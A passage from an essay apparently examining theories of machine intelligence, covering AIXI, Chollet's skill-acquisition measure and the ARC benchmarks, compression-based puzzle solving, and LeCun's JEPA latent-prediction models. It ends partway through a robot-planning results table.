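Suppose there were only two environments, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so that the simpler one has eight times the weight. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other scores $8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 7.3$, while an agent with the opposite results scores $8 \times 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.7$. In the full sum, an agent can't score well by mastering only one environment, because thousands of others of similar length carry similar weight.

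The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI. At time $t$, with $e$ standing for an observation together with its reward $r$, AIXI chooses the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is Solomonoff's prior, adapted to programs that take the agent's actions as input. It runs over every program $q$ that would have produced the agent's whole history and the imagined future, and weights each by its length. The rest of the formula is planning. AIXI considers every sequence of actions and results up to some horizon $m$, assumes it will choose well at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is incomputable, like universal induction.

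Prediction is therefore only one of the two parts. If every "max" in the formula were replaced with "min", the resulting agent would have exactly the same beliefs as AIXI but would always pick the action it expects to turn out worst. Its universal intelligence would be close to the bottom of the scale. Pretraining similarly gives a base model predictions but no goals. On this definition, even an ideal predictor would still need something like the reinforcement learning that developers now add, as the weak reading of the sufficiency argument allows.

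### The choice of reference machine

$K(\mu)$ depends on which universal computer runs the programs. For Solomonoff's predictor, a bad choice adds a fixed number of bits to its total loss, and enough data will make up for it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its actions determine which data it receives.

A universal computer can be chosen so that its shortest programs describe a world where doing anything other than sitting still leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI built on that machine sits still, and because it never tries anything else, no amount of experience corrects its belief, even if the belief is completely false. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable machine can make AIXI behave in almost any computable way, as long as that behaviour earns a little reward. The choice of machine also affects universal intelligence scores. For any computable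 agent, however foolish, some machine gives it nearly the highest possible score, and an AIXI built for one machine can score near the bottom on another.

These extreme cases probably won't arise with a natural, simple machine. But no one has formally defined which machines are natural, and the formula was supposed to replace such intuitions. Universal intelligence remains useful for stating precisely what an ideal agent would do, but ranking agents requires choosing a machine, and the theory doesn't determine which one.

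### A lookup table that answers everything

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of limited length. It finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply next to it. The machine would pass Turing's test, yet Block argued that it has the intelligence of a toaster, since all the thinking was done by the people who wrote the table. (No such table could exist. With OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary, there are about $10^{100}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens.)

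Legg and Hutter's formula can't exclude Block's lookup table. It counts the complexity of the environments but scores the agent only by the rewards it earns, so a table that behaves like a clever agent gets the same score as that agent. The compression test does exclude the table, because its size would count against it, and a program that worked out the same replies from general principles would be vastly smaller. This seems to me the best argument for including compression in the definition. Compression separates storing answers from being able to produce them, and Block's example depends on that difference.

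### Kepler and the stenographer

Compression alone can't distinguish understanding from efficient notation, however. Suppose each entry in Brahe's catalogue takes 60 bits, 30 for the label (the planet, date and time) and 30 for the position. A shorthand that cuts the label to 5 bits and leaves the position unchanged reduces the entry to 35 bits. Kepler's laws predict the position so well that only 8 bits of correction remain, but they don't shorten the label, so the entry takes 38 bits. The shorthand compresses the catalogue slightly more, but it doesn't help predict where Venus will be next month, as Kepler's laws do.

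Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" for this reason. Someone can compress the same data by understanding the planets or by understanding the notation. They make the same point about zip files, where the program exploits patterns in the text and not in its subject. For language models, they would ask whether the compression captures word patterns, grammar or the world that the text describes, rather than whether a system "merely compresses".

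If comprehension is compression, as Chaitin said, that question cannot arise. In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave a more careful version, in which a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation, and a way of using it, that generates *useful* information about the phenomenon from a shorter description. Shorthand generates nothing useful about Venus that the catalogue didn't already contain, so Wilkenfeld can say that the stenographer understands notation and Kepler understands planets. But this distinction then depends on usefulness, not on the number of bits.

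Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding explains compression, rather than the reverse. In their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model that shares its structure. The model makes the domain predictable, and whatever is predictable doesn't need to be stored separately. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding, its "representational shadow" in their words. Successful compression is good evidence that something lies behind it, but it isn't enough to identify exactly what.

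They also discuss a case in which greater economy makes reasoning harder. In 1913 the logician Henry Sheffer showed that one symbol, meaning "not both", can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives of logic. The dictionary shrinks to a single entry, but "A or B" becomes

$$(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$$

and longer statements grow much worse. Anyone who counts the bits for the statements as well as for the dictionary will find that the system costs more in everyday use. For a logician studying how the connectives relate to one another, the same discovery is a real advance, so the value of a compression depends on the task.

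### Understanding that people cannot follow

Queloz and Beckmann write the general trade-off as a quantity that a learner tries to make small:

$$L(D \mid M) + \lambda\, L(M)$$

$L(M)$ is the length of the model, $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the data once the model is known, and $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity matters. With $\lambda = 1$, this is essentially how the Hutter Prize scores entries. People have reasons to set $\lambda$ high, since they must remember, demonstrate and teach what they understand. A laboratory that trains a network only to lower its loss sets $\lambda$ close to zero, which leads to the opaque understanding that Queloz and Beckmann expect of such systems and also attribute to climate models. Historians are at the opposite extreme, with models that are simple and easy to share but predict little.

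On this view, a large language model might understand a great deal and still fail the Hutter Prize's test completely. This view fits the comparison between Chinchilla and fx2-cmix better than the compression definition does. It is less clear about degrees of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann say understanding is deeper when a model is more compressed, more accurate and wider in scope. A language model is far wider in scope than Newton's laws but far less compressed, and they don't say how to weigh scope against compression.

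Their signs of understanding are easier to use. Someone who understands a domain can explain it concisely and handle unfamiliar and hypothetical cases, and their errors follow a pattern, while someone without understanding fails erratically. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest taxi routes did badly by this standard, since a few random detours caused many of its routes to fail. Block's table would show all these signs, so they are evidence of understanding but can't define it.

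### How people and language models sort birds

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared how people and language models group things into concepts. People use concepts to compress their experience, so the word "bird" covers both robins and blue jays and leaves out much of the detail about each. They also keep distinctions within a concept, so that a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. The study took people's judgments of how well items fit categories such as birds or furniture, collected in classic experiments from the 1970s, and compared them with groupings based on the models' token embeddings. Its measure combined the information needed to say which group an item belongs to with the detail lost by treating the group's members alike.

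Shani and colleagues found that the models' broad groups matched human categories fairly well, but the models captured little of what makes some members more typical than others. By their measure, the models' groupings were also more efficient than the human ones. They concluded that language models favour aggressive statistical compression, while people accept a less compact system in return for nuance and flexibility. If so, better compression can mean a worse grasp of the distinctions people care about, which is a problem for Chaitin's dictum.

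The measure may favour the models, though, because it calculates lost detail from distances between the models' own embeddings. Groups formed from those distances will appear to lose less detail than groups that people formed for other reasons. A token's embedding is also only the starting point of a model's computation, and the model may use context to recover a distinction that the embedding blurs.

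The result does not necessarily contradict Queloz and Beckmann, who expect human understanding to be unusually compressed. They are describing the principles people state and teach, whereas Shani and colleagues measured how people sort everyday things. People can pass on the concept of a bird without reducing it to a few laws, since a child can learn it from a few robins.

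## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills from little evidence, as a child does when learning what a bird is from a few robins. He thought that AI researchers had been measuring skill instead. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can raise a system's skill at a given task to any level without making it better at coping with a different one. Block's table of replies is the extreme case, because its makers supplied all of its skill.

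According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar concern in everyday life. We usually see only a small part of what a pilot or doctor has done, mostly in routine conditions, so we look for signs of understanding to guess who will cope when conditions change.

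### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalising the tasks require. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. In simplified form,

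$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\, w_T \cdot \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in the chosen range. (The full version also averages over the different courses of practice that could bring the system to the required skill.) The other terms are:

- $w_T$, the value that the tester places on reaching a set level of skill at the task.
- $G_T$, the generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that handles every practice situation perfectly, and the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the real task. $G_T$ is the share of the real task's program that someone who had only the practice program would still have to find. It is 0 if the practice program already does the job.
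- $P_T$, the priors, meaning the share of the real task's program that the system contained before any practice.
- $E_T$, the experience, meaning the relevant information that practice offered and the system didn't already have, again as a share of the real task's program. This can exceed 1, because a system that fails to take in a fact is charged for it again the next time it appears.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, so a test of skill would rank them equal. For both, $w_T = 1$, $G_T = 0.5$ and $P_T = 0.2$. One takes in everything relevant the first time it sees it, so its $E_T$ is 0.8 and it scores 0.5/1 = 0.5. The other needs to see the same information many times, so its $E_T$ is 3.8 and it scores 0.5/4 = 0.125.

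Only relevant information counts in $P_T$ and $E_T$. If a language model has read a trillion words about law and cookery, that reading does not count against it when the task is a puzzle about coloured squares. Both terms are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities, which are incomputable, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system. The formula is useful mainly as a guide to building tests.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring new skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The reservation is fair, because by Chollet's definition a scholar who has slowly mastered ten languages is less intelligent than a quick beginner, and many people would hesitate to agree.

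### Why Chollet doesn't accept compression

In an interview some time after the paper, Chollet said he had once believed that cognition is compression but had come to see the idea as badly flawed. He argued that the shortest program that would have guided a ten-year-old perfectly through life so far would be useless for the next seventy years. People keep many things that have not yet been useful because they don't know what they will need. Similarly, an investor who compressed twenty years of share prices into the best possible trading strategy would get an instruction to buy Apple and later Tesla, whereas a sensible investor holds a varied portfolio. On his account, compression is one of the tools of cognition, but it conflicts with hedging, which minds must also do.

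In the formula, $G_T$ is 0 whenever the shortest program that fits the practice also handles the real task, so a task that can be solved purely by compressing past experience adds nothing to the score.

This is a strong objection to a system that keeps a single, maximally compressed account of its past. It is weaker against universal induction, which keeps every program consistent with the data. In the example with the string 010101, the longer program still held one thirty-third of the weight, in case the simpler one was wrong. This ideal predictor therefore holds a varied portfolio, though a small one. Real systems have limited memory, however, so they have to discard something, and how they choose what to discard matters.

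*I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a blog post by Princeton researchers, treats discarding information as an advantage. An MP3 file drops frequencies that people can't hear, and a JPEG drops colour differences too subtle for them to notice. The post argues that a language model generalises well for the same reason, since lossless compression only memorises. But the comparison also supports Chollet's argument, because MP3's designers knew what they could discard from knowing who would be listening, while a learner that will face unfamiliar tasks doesn't know what it can discard. For language models, the post only tentatively suggests a goal, which is to generate responses that people prefer.

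Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks to count. Their universal intelligence covers every computable environment, while he argues that human intelligence is specialised and that a useful test should keep to the kinds of task people can learn. His example is drawing a route through a set of dots. People quickly find a nearly shortest route. Finding the longest route looks like an equally general problem, but people do worse at it than they would by always going to the farthest remaining dot.

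### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to apply his definition. It is the set of grid puzzles that CompressARC was tested on, and researchers now call it ARC-AGI-1. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private. A solver usually sees about three examples of a rule and must get every cell of its answer right. In one puzzle, every object shifts one square to the right. In another, a large object shrinks and takes the colour of some scattered dots.

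The design tries to hold two terms of the formula fixed, experience and priors. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with a handful of examples. For priors, Chollet drew on psychologists' work on what infants know and allowed four kinds of knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, how to count and compare small numbers, and basic geometry and topology. Solving the puzzles requires no language or knowledge learned in school. If all solvers have these priors and get the same examples, differences in their scores should reflect how well they learn.

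Chollet listed several weaknesses himself. Nobody had measured the generalisation difficulty of the puzzles or checked that success on them predicts success at anything else. The thousand puzzles might overlap too much, and answers are marked only right or wrong, so a near miss earns no credit. One of these worries proved justified, since Liao and Gu list a brute-force search through possible rules, with no learning, that solved 40% of the private evaluation puzzles. A sizeable share of the puzzles therefore didn't require much intelligence in Chollet's sense.

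The design also can't control what a system learned before the test. A developer can write thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them to improve its skill at ARC, which is what Chollet warned about. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers but not from practising on the same kinds of rule.

### Scores, and games without instructions

Early language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet took this as a sign that larger models were not becoming more intelligent. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes deep learning models as curves fitted to data that can store information but adapt poorly to novelty. By the end of 2024, a system based on a large language model had scored 87.5% on the test. In January 2025, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet wrote that passing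 the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how much.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the puzzles harder by requiring solvers to combine several rules. Although the test was built to resist trained skill, the best score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026. This weakens any claim that language models cannot adapt to new rules, at least once developers have trained them to reason.

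The organisers had already planned for ARC-AGI-3 to test more than the static reasoning covered by earlier versions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, it would add exploration, planning, memory and working out what the goal is. This is close to Chollet's first idea for ARC, which he described in the same interview. He had wanted to count the attempts a solver needed, which would allow more ambiguous puzzles and let solvers test hypotheses.

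ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the player gets no instructions and must discover what each action does, which object it controls and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones recombine what the earlier ones introduced. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that infers programs to work out unknown environments, lists 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 games that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 private games for the competition.

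The score measures how many actions a system takes compared with people who are playing for the first time. If people needed $h$ actions for a level and the system needed $a$, which is more, its score on that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system scores 25% for finishing it in 40 actions and 1% for finishing it in 200. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing. A low score could therefore come from failing levels or from finishing them inefficiently, since a system that finished every level with ten times the human number of actions would get 1% overall.

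*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that no frontier model reached 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In July the ARC Prize Foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra could have got that score by finishing every level with about 1.26 times as many actions as people took, or by matching human efficiency on most levels and failing the rest.

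On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), concludes that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation uses 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and does not claim that Astra is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Astra comes very close to that standard in these games by the higher score, but falls short by the lower one. The choice between the scores depends on whether the context software counts as part of the system or as help from its developers.

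### What the action count leaves out

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, then deliberately combines them into one number, the count of actions. This allows people and machines to be compared, because both act by pressing buttons. But the count leaves out a lot, including thinking time, so a model that thinks for an hour before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once. A benchmark of efficiency can thus reward using more computation, and the squared penalty strengthens this incentive because it makes careless experiments lower the score more.

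*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* distinguishes two settings for testing ARC-AGI-3 systems. In the public contest, entrants have one graphics processor, no internet connection and nine hours for the hidden games. Researchers who call frontier models over the internet have no time limit and usually test on the public games. Scores from the two settings measure different things, so the paper rightly lists them separately.

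The larger omission is training, since the action count includes a system's experience inside the game but nothing it learned earlier. A defender of Chollet's definition can say that a test should treat people the same way, since a human player's score doesn't count what they learned in childhood. A critic can answer that Astra's training may have included a great many games, though none of the hidden ones, and that its developers knew what kind of test was coming. Neither side can show how much of the rise from under 1% to 62.7% came from better learning in general and how much from practice at learning games.

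The rise is at most evidence for the weak reading of the sufficiency argument, because these models were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Chollet's side can claim only that the test continued to serve its purpose for a few months.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

CompressARC, Liao and Gu's program that starts each puzzle untrained, connects the two definitions most directly. It learns a new skill from almost no experience, which is what Chollet wants to measure, and it does so only by shortening a description.

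Liao and Gu present the problem as code golf, a game in which programmers write the shortest program they can for a task. Here the program must print all the ARC puzzles exactly, except that it may fill in the missing answers with anything. A program that encoded the rule behind a puzzle would be shorter than one that stored the grids cell by cell. It would also fill in the missing grid correctly without extra code, because the rule already covers that grid. A wrong answer would usually need extra bits to describe the exception.

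Searching through all programs would take too long, so they fixed a template and left gaps in it. The template draws random numbers, passes them through a small network, gets a probability for every colour in every cell and draws a grid from those probabilities. Two seeds complete it. One selects random numbers that suit the puzzle, and the other selects a draw in which the known grids come out exactly right. A better network makes the known grids more probable, so the seeds can be shorter. Finding the actual seeds would take time that grows exponentially with their length, but there are formulas for how long they would be:

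$$\text{bits} \approx \text{information in the random input} + \text{loss on the known grids}$$

The loss is the same cross-entropy that language models minimise in pretraining. CompressARC adjusts the network 2,000 times to lower this loss. Like the other methods in the table, it gets two guesses per puzzle.

| Method | What it learned from | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search for rules | Nothing | 40% |
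| Ordinary network | The one puzzle | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The one puzzle | 20% |
| Variant of a small reasoning network called HRM | The test puzzles | 31% |
| Networks trained only on ARC data | ARC puzzles | 40.3% |
| System based on a large language model | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. CompressARC also solved 34.75% of the training puzzles, but those had guided its design, so the 20% on evaluation puzzles is the fairer figure.

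CompressARC's lead over the ordinary network is evidence that compression can produce quick learning, though part of that lead comes from knowledge that Liao and Gu built in. The network treats rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has operations for shifting things by one square and for extending a value along a row or column, which ARC rules often need. In Chollet's terms, it has large priors and very little experience.

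The result is also awkward for Chollet's formula. If the shortest rule that fits a puzzle's examples also gives the right answer for the new grid, then $G_T$ is 0 and solving the puzzle adds nothing to the score, even though ARC seems to be made of such puzzles. Taken literally, the formula counts a solution only when the shortest rule for the examples is wrong or incomplete. A defender could reply that people rarely find the shortest rule either, and that the achievement is getting near it from three examples, but that achievement would be a kind of compression.

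### Where the two measures agree

Specifying which bits to count resolves some of the disagreement. For example, two learners each predict a stream of 100 items. The quick learner's loss is 1 bit on each of the first 5 items and 0.1 bits on each of the other 95, a total of 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 bits. The slow learner's loss is 1 bit on each of the first 50 items and 0.1 bits on each of the other 50, a total of 50 + 5 = 55 bits. Both finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per item, so the loss of the finished models doesn't distinguish them. Online code length, which adds up the loss on every item, including those predicted during learning, is nearly four times higher for the slow learner.

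Chollet's criticism of compression therefore applies most strongly to the loss of an already trained model, which is what scaling laws are used to forecast. It applies much less to online code length, which rewards learning from few examples. CompressARC falls in the second category, because it counts code length from zero for each new puzzle.

The length of the stream matters, however. A third learner, which has already seen plenty of similar items, pays 0.1 bits from the start.

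| Learner | Final loss per item | Bits for 100 items | Bits for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 14.5 | 1,004.5 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 55 | 1,045 |
| Already trained | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Over 10,000 items from one source, the slow learner's total is only 4% higher than the quick one's, which is hard to notice in bits per item. If the 10,000 items are instead 100 unrelated tasks of 100 items each, and the learners have to start again on every task, the quick learner's total is 1,450 bits and the slow one's is 5,500. A program's score on one long file such as enwik9 depends mostly on how well it predicts in the end, while its score on many short tasks, like the very short ones in ARC, depends on how fast it learns.

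A slow learner can also be the better choice. Suppose it needs 1 bit for each of the first 50 items, then only 0.02 bits per item because it has found a deeper pattern. It needs 51 bits for the first 100 items, far more than the quick learner, but its total is lower after about 556 items. Whether someone prefers it depends on how long they expect tasks to last. Chollet's formula leaves this choice to whoever sets the required level of skill and the value $w_T$.

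### Which tasks, and who pays for the priors

Chollet's puzzles, Legg and Hutter's environments and the Hutter Prize's encyclopedia are very different tests. The choice among them changes who ranks highest, and no theorem determines which one to use. In the example with the dots, people would look clever or stupid depending on whether a tester asked for the shortest route or the longest.

The already trained learner has the lowest total in both columns because its earlier training let it predict well from the first item. The harder question is how to count that training. If a test ignores it, a learner can gain any skill beforehand without penalty. If a test counts the whole model, as the Hutter Prize does, the 140 gigabytes of Chinchilla's weights far exceed any saving on a short task, even though hardly any of them are relevant to the task. Chollet's $P_T$ counts only the relevant part,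 which is sensible, but it can't be computed.

Benchmark designers get around this by choosing tasks on which nobody should have much of a head start and keeping them secret. That works as long as developers haven't trained on something similar, which outsiders can seldom check. The method also assumes that the human baseline is neutral. A person playing an ARC-AGI-3 game for the first time has years of experience handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games, plus whatever abilities are innate. A language model has been trained on trillions of words, many of them about games, and nobody has a common unit for measuring these two kinds of head start.

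## Predicting the data or predicting a summary of it

Some of a person's head start on new tasks comes from years of watching things fall, roll and vanish behind other things. Video could give a machine similar experience, and the most direct way to apply what worked for text is to train a model to predict missing pixels. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Sutskever that a system can learn how the world works by learning to predict it, but he thinks it is a mistake to make it predict raw data.

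LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a position paper that nobody can predict every pixel of a future video, because it contains details like the texture of a carpet and leaves moving in the wind. He proposed that models instead predict a learned summary of the missing part, without such details. This is called latent-space prediction, where "latent" means that the summary exists only inside the network.

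### A ball and a hedge

Suppose a ball rolls past a hedge on a windy day and a model has to predict the next frame of the video. Leaves fill 10,000 pixels, and even the best predictor needs 2 bits for each, or 20,000 bits. A model that ignores the ball's motion has to spread its probability evenly over 1,024 possible positions, so it needs 10 bits to encode the right one. A model that tracks the ball's speed and direction needs almost none. Tracking the ball therefore lowers the loss by about 0.05%. If the model's probabilities for the leaves are slightly wrong and it uses 1% more bits on them than necessary, the loss rises by 200 bits, twenty times the reduction from tracking the ball.

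The detective novel had the same problem. The 20,000 bits of entropy are the same for every model, so the harm comes from the excess loss. A model of limited size has to use much of its capacity on how leaves usually look and flutter, because that is where it can reduce the loss most. A large enough model with enough data would learn about both the leaves and the ball. LeCun's argument is about how much capacity and data this takes, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that the best predictor must track whatever affects the data.

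### Encoder, predictor and target

LeCun called his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The best-known large example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of video. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and hides some of them.
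2. A network called the encoder, with up to a billion parameters, turns each visible block into a vector.
3. A much smaller network, the predictor, receives these vectors along with markers for the positions of the hidden blocks. It outputs a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip and produces the vectors that the predictor should have produced.
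5. The software adjusts the encoder and predictor to shrink the difference between the predicted vectors and the target vectors.

With $x$ for the visible blocks, $y$ for the whole clip, $\Delta$ for the position markers, $E$ for the encoder, $\bar E$ for the target encoder and $P$ for the predictor, the loss is

$$\big\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar E(y) \big\|_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the hidden blocks.

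In the hedge example, the encoder could learn to produce vectors that record the ball's position and speed, and little about the rest of the scene except that it contains leaves. Those vectors are easy to predict, and nearly all the remaining error is in the ball's position and speed.

Some things are both unpredictable and important. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The video so far doesn't show whether it will turn left or right, but a useful summary can't leave that out. His full design therefore gives the predictor an extra input, which can stand for "left" or "right", and varying it produces the different possible futures. The loss for V-JEPA 2 has no such input, so the model's predictor makes a single prediction for each hidden block.

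### Collapse

If the encoder learned to turn every video into the same vector, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the vectors would contain no information about the videos. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the vectors vary along only a few of their many dimensions. A next-token predictor can't collapse in this way because its targets are words from existing text, which training can't change.

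Early remedies trained the network to give different inputs different vectors. LeCun argued that these contrastive methods might need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. V-JEPA 2 uses a slowly changing target instead. After each training step, the software updates the target encoder's parameters $\bar\theta$ from the encoder's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

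with $m$ close to 1. If $m$ is 0.999, the target moves a thousandth of the way towards the encoder at each step. Training never adjusts the target directly to reduce the loss, so the two encoders can't simply rush to agree on a constant. A constant would still give a loss of zero, however, so the formula itself does not rule it out.

Another approach, VICReg, adds explicit rules. Each component of the vectors must vary by at least a set amount across each batch of examples, so no component can be constant. Different components must also be uncorrelated, so that they do not all record the same fact.

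Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compared designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They wanted to derive a rule from the purpose of the vectors, which is to serve later tasks not yet specified. Suppose two encoders capture the same features, but one stretches its vectors along some directions and squeezes them along others. Balestriero and LeCun proved that a simple linear model with the usual penalty on large coefficients will always be more biased on some later task if it uses the stretched vectors. After also analysing two other kinds of simple learner, they concluded that the best arrangement is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction. This arrangement favours no direction, which makes sense when nobody knows which directions later tasks will depend on.

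To enforce this, LeJEPA projects the vectors onto many random lines and penalises the network if the points on a line don't follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would put every point in the same place on each line, so it would be penalised. This takes about 50 lines of code and has one setting to tune, the balance between the penalty and the prediction error. The method worked without a slow target encoder on more than 60 network designs. With a simple linear classifier on top of the frozen network, it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet.

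### A loss without a floor to compare it with

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the loss is no longer a code length, and no receiver could reconstruct the video from the summary. If an encoder's vectors all became half as long, the loss would halve even though the vectors contained the same information. LeJEPA prevents this by fixing the distribution of the vectors, but it can't ensure that they contain what a user will need. An encoder could fill part of its summary with the digits of a clock in the corner of the screen, which are varied and easy to predict but useless.

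LeCun accepted both drawbacks. He wrote that "we lose the ability to generate outputs", and that the designs of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what a JEPA keeps. He suggested adding outputs that predict quantities a developer already knows to be relevant. This may help, but it reintroduces human judgement about what matters, which pretraining on raw text mostly avoids.

This greatly weakens the sufficiency argument. The theorems that link prediction to hidden states assume that the predictor has to get the probabilities of the actual data right, and a JEPA does not. The entropy of the data also sets no floor on a JEPA's loss, and there is no common unit like bits per character for comparing two JEPAs with different encoders. A lower loss indicates a better model only if other evidence shows that the network has kept the right information.

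Researchers have found partial substitutes. In LeJEPA's tests on ImageNet, the training loss closely tracked the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's vectors. Balestriero and LeCun present it as the first practical loss for choosing between such models without labelled data. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that connects a JEPA's prediction error to how much worse its plans are than the best ones, with a trade-off that depends on the length of the vectors. Both results need conditions beyond a low prediction error, whereas a low excess loss on text is informative by itself, even if it is weak evidence about rare abilities.

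### When each method keeps the ball

Reconstructing the input has the opposite weakness, because it can preserve irrelevant details, such as the leaves, and lose important ones, such as the ball. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out when each weakness occurs in linear models, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Both methods distort each training example at random, for instance by adding noise. The reconstruction method compresses the distorted version into a few numbers and tries to restore the original from them. The joint-embedding method compresses two distorted versions of the same example and tries to make the resulting numbers match, while a constraint keeps it from giving every example the same numbers.

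Suppose the features of the data vary independently. Let $v$ be how much a feature varies across the data (its variance) and $a$ the extra variance that the distortions add to it. Their solutions then reduce to a score for each feature, and the encoder keeps the features with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

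Reconstruction tends to learn features that account for a lot of the picture. Joint embedding selects features only by the share of their variation that comes from the data rather than the distortions, so it can learn a tiny feature instead of a huge one. The table's numbers for the ball and the leaves are invented.

| Feature | Variance in the data | Variance from distortion | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
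|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Leaves in a strong wind | 100 | 20 | 9.1 | 0.83 |
| Leaves in a light breeze | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose the encoder can keep only one feature. In a strong wind, reconstruction keeps the leaves and joint embedding keeps the ball. In a light breeze, reconstruction keeps the ball because the leaves barely affect the picture, while joint embedding keeps the leaves because the distortions happened not to change them. A developer could make reconstruction keep the ball in the strong wind, but only with distortions that add a variance of about 10,900 to the leaves, compared with just over 10 for joint embedding.

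Van Assel and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that reconstruction is better when the irrelevant part of the data is weak and joint embedding is better when it is strong. More data can correct a poor choice of distortions in supervised learning, but not in either of these methods. Their experiments with deep networks supported the main point, as joint-embedding methods held up considerably better than a reconstruction method on badly corrupted images.

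The theory gives LeCun a good argument about video of windy hedges, but it doesn't show how much ordinary video is like that. It also shifts the difficulty to choosing distortions that affect the irrelevant features more than the relevant ones.

### Planning with a robot arm

To test whether V-JEPA 2's summaries are useful for acting, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The new predictor also receives the arm's position and its next command, so it can forecast the summary of the next frame for any command.

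To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal as vectors. It samples hundreds of possible commands, forecasts the result of each, and keeps those whose forecasts are closest to the goal's vectors. It then samples new commands near the ones it kept, and repeats this for several rounds. The arm carries out the best command, the camera takes a new picture, and the whole process starts again.

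Assran and colleagues compared this system with two others. One was Octo, a model that learns to imitate human operators. The other was Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which they adapted to plan in the same way. They ran ten trials per task in a laboratory that did not appear in the robot training data:

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
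| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

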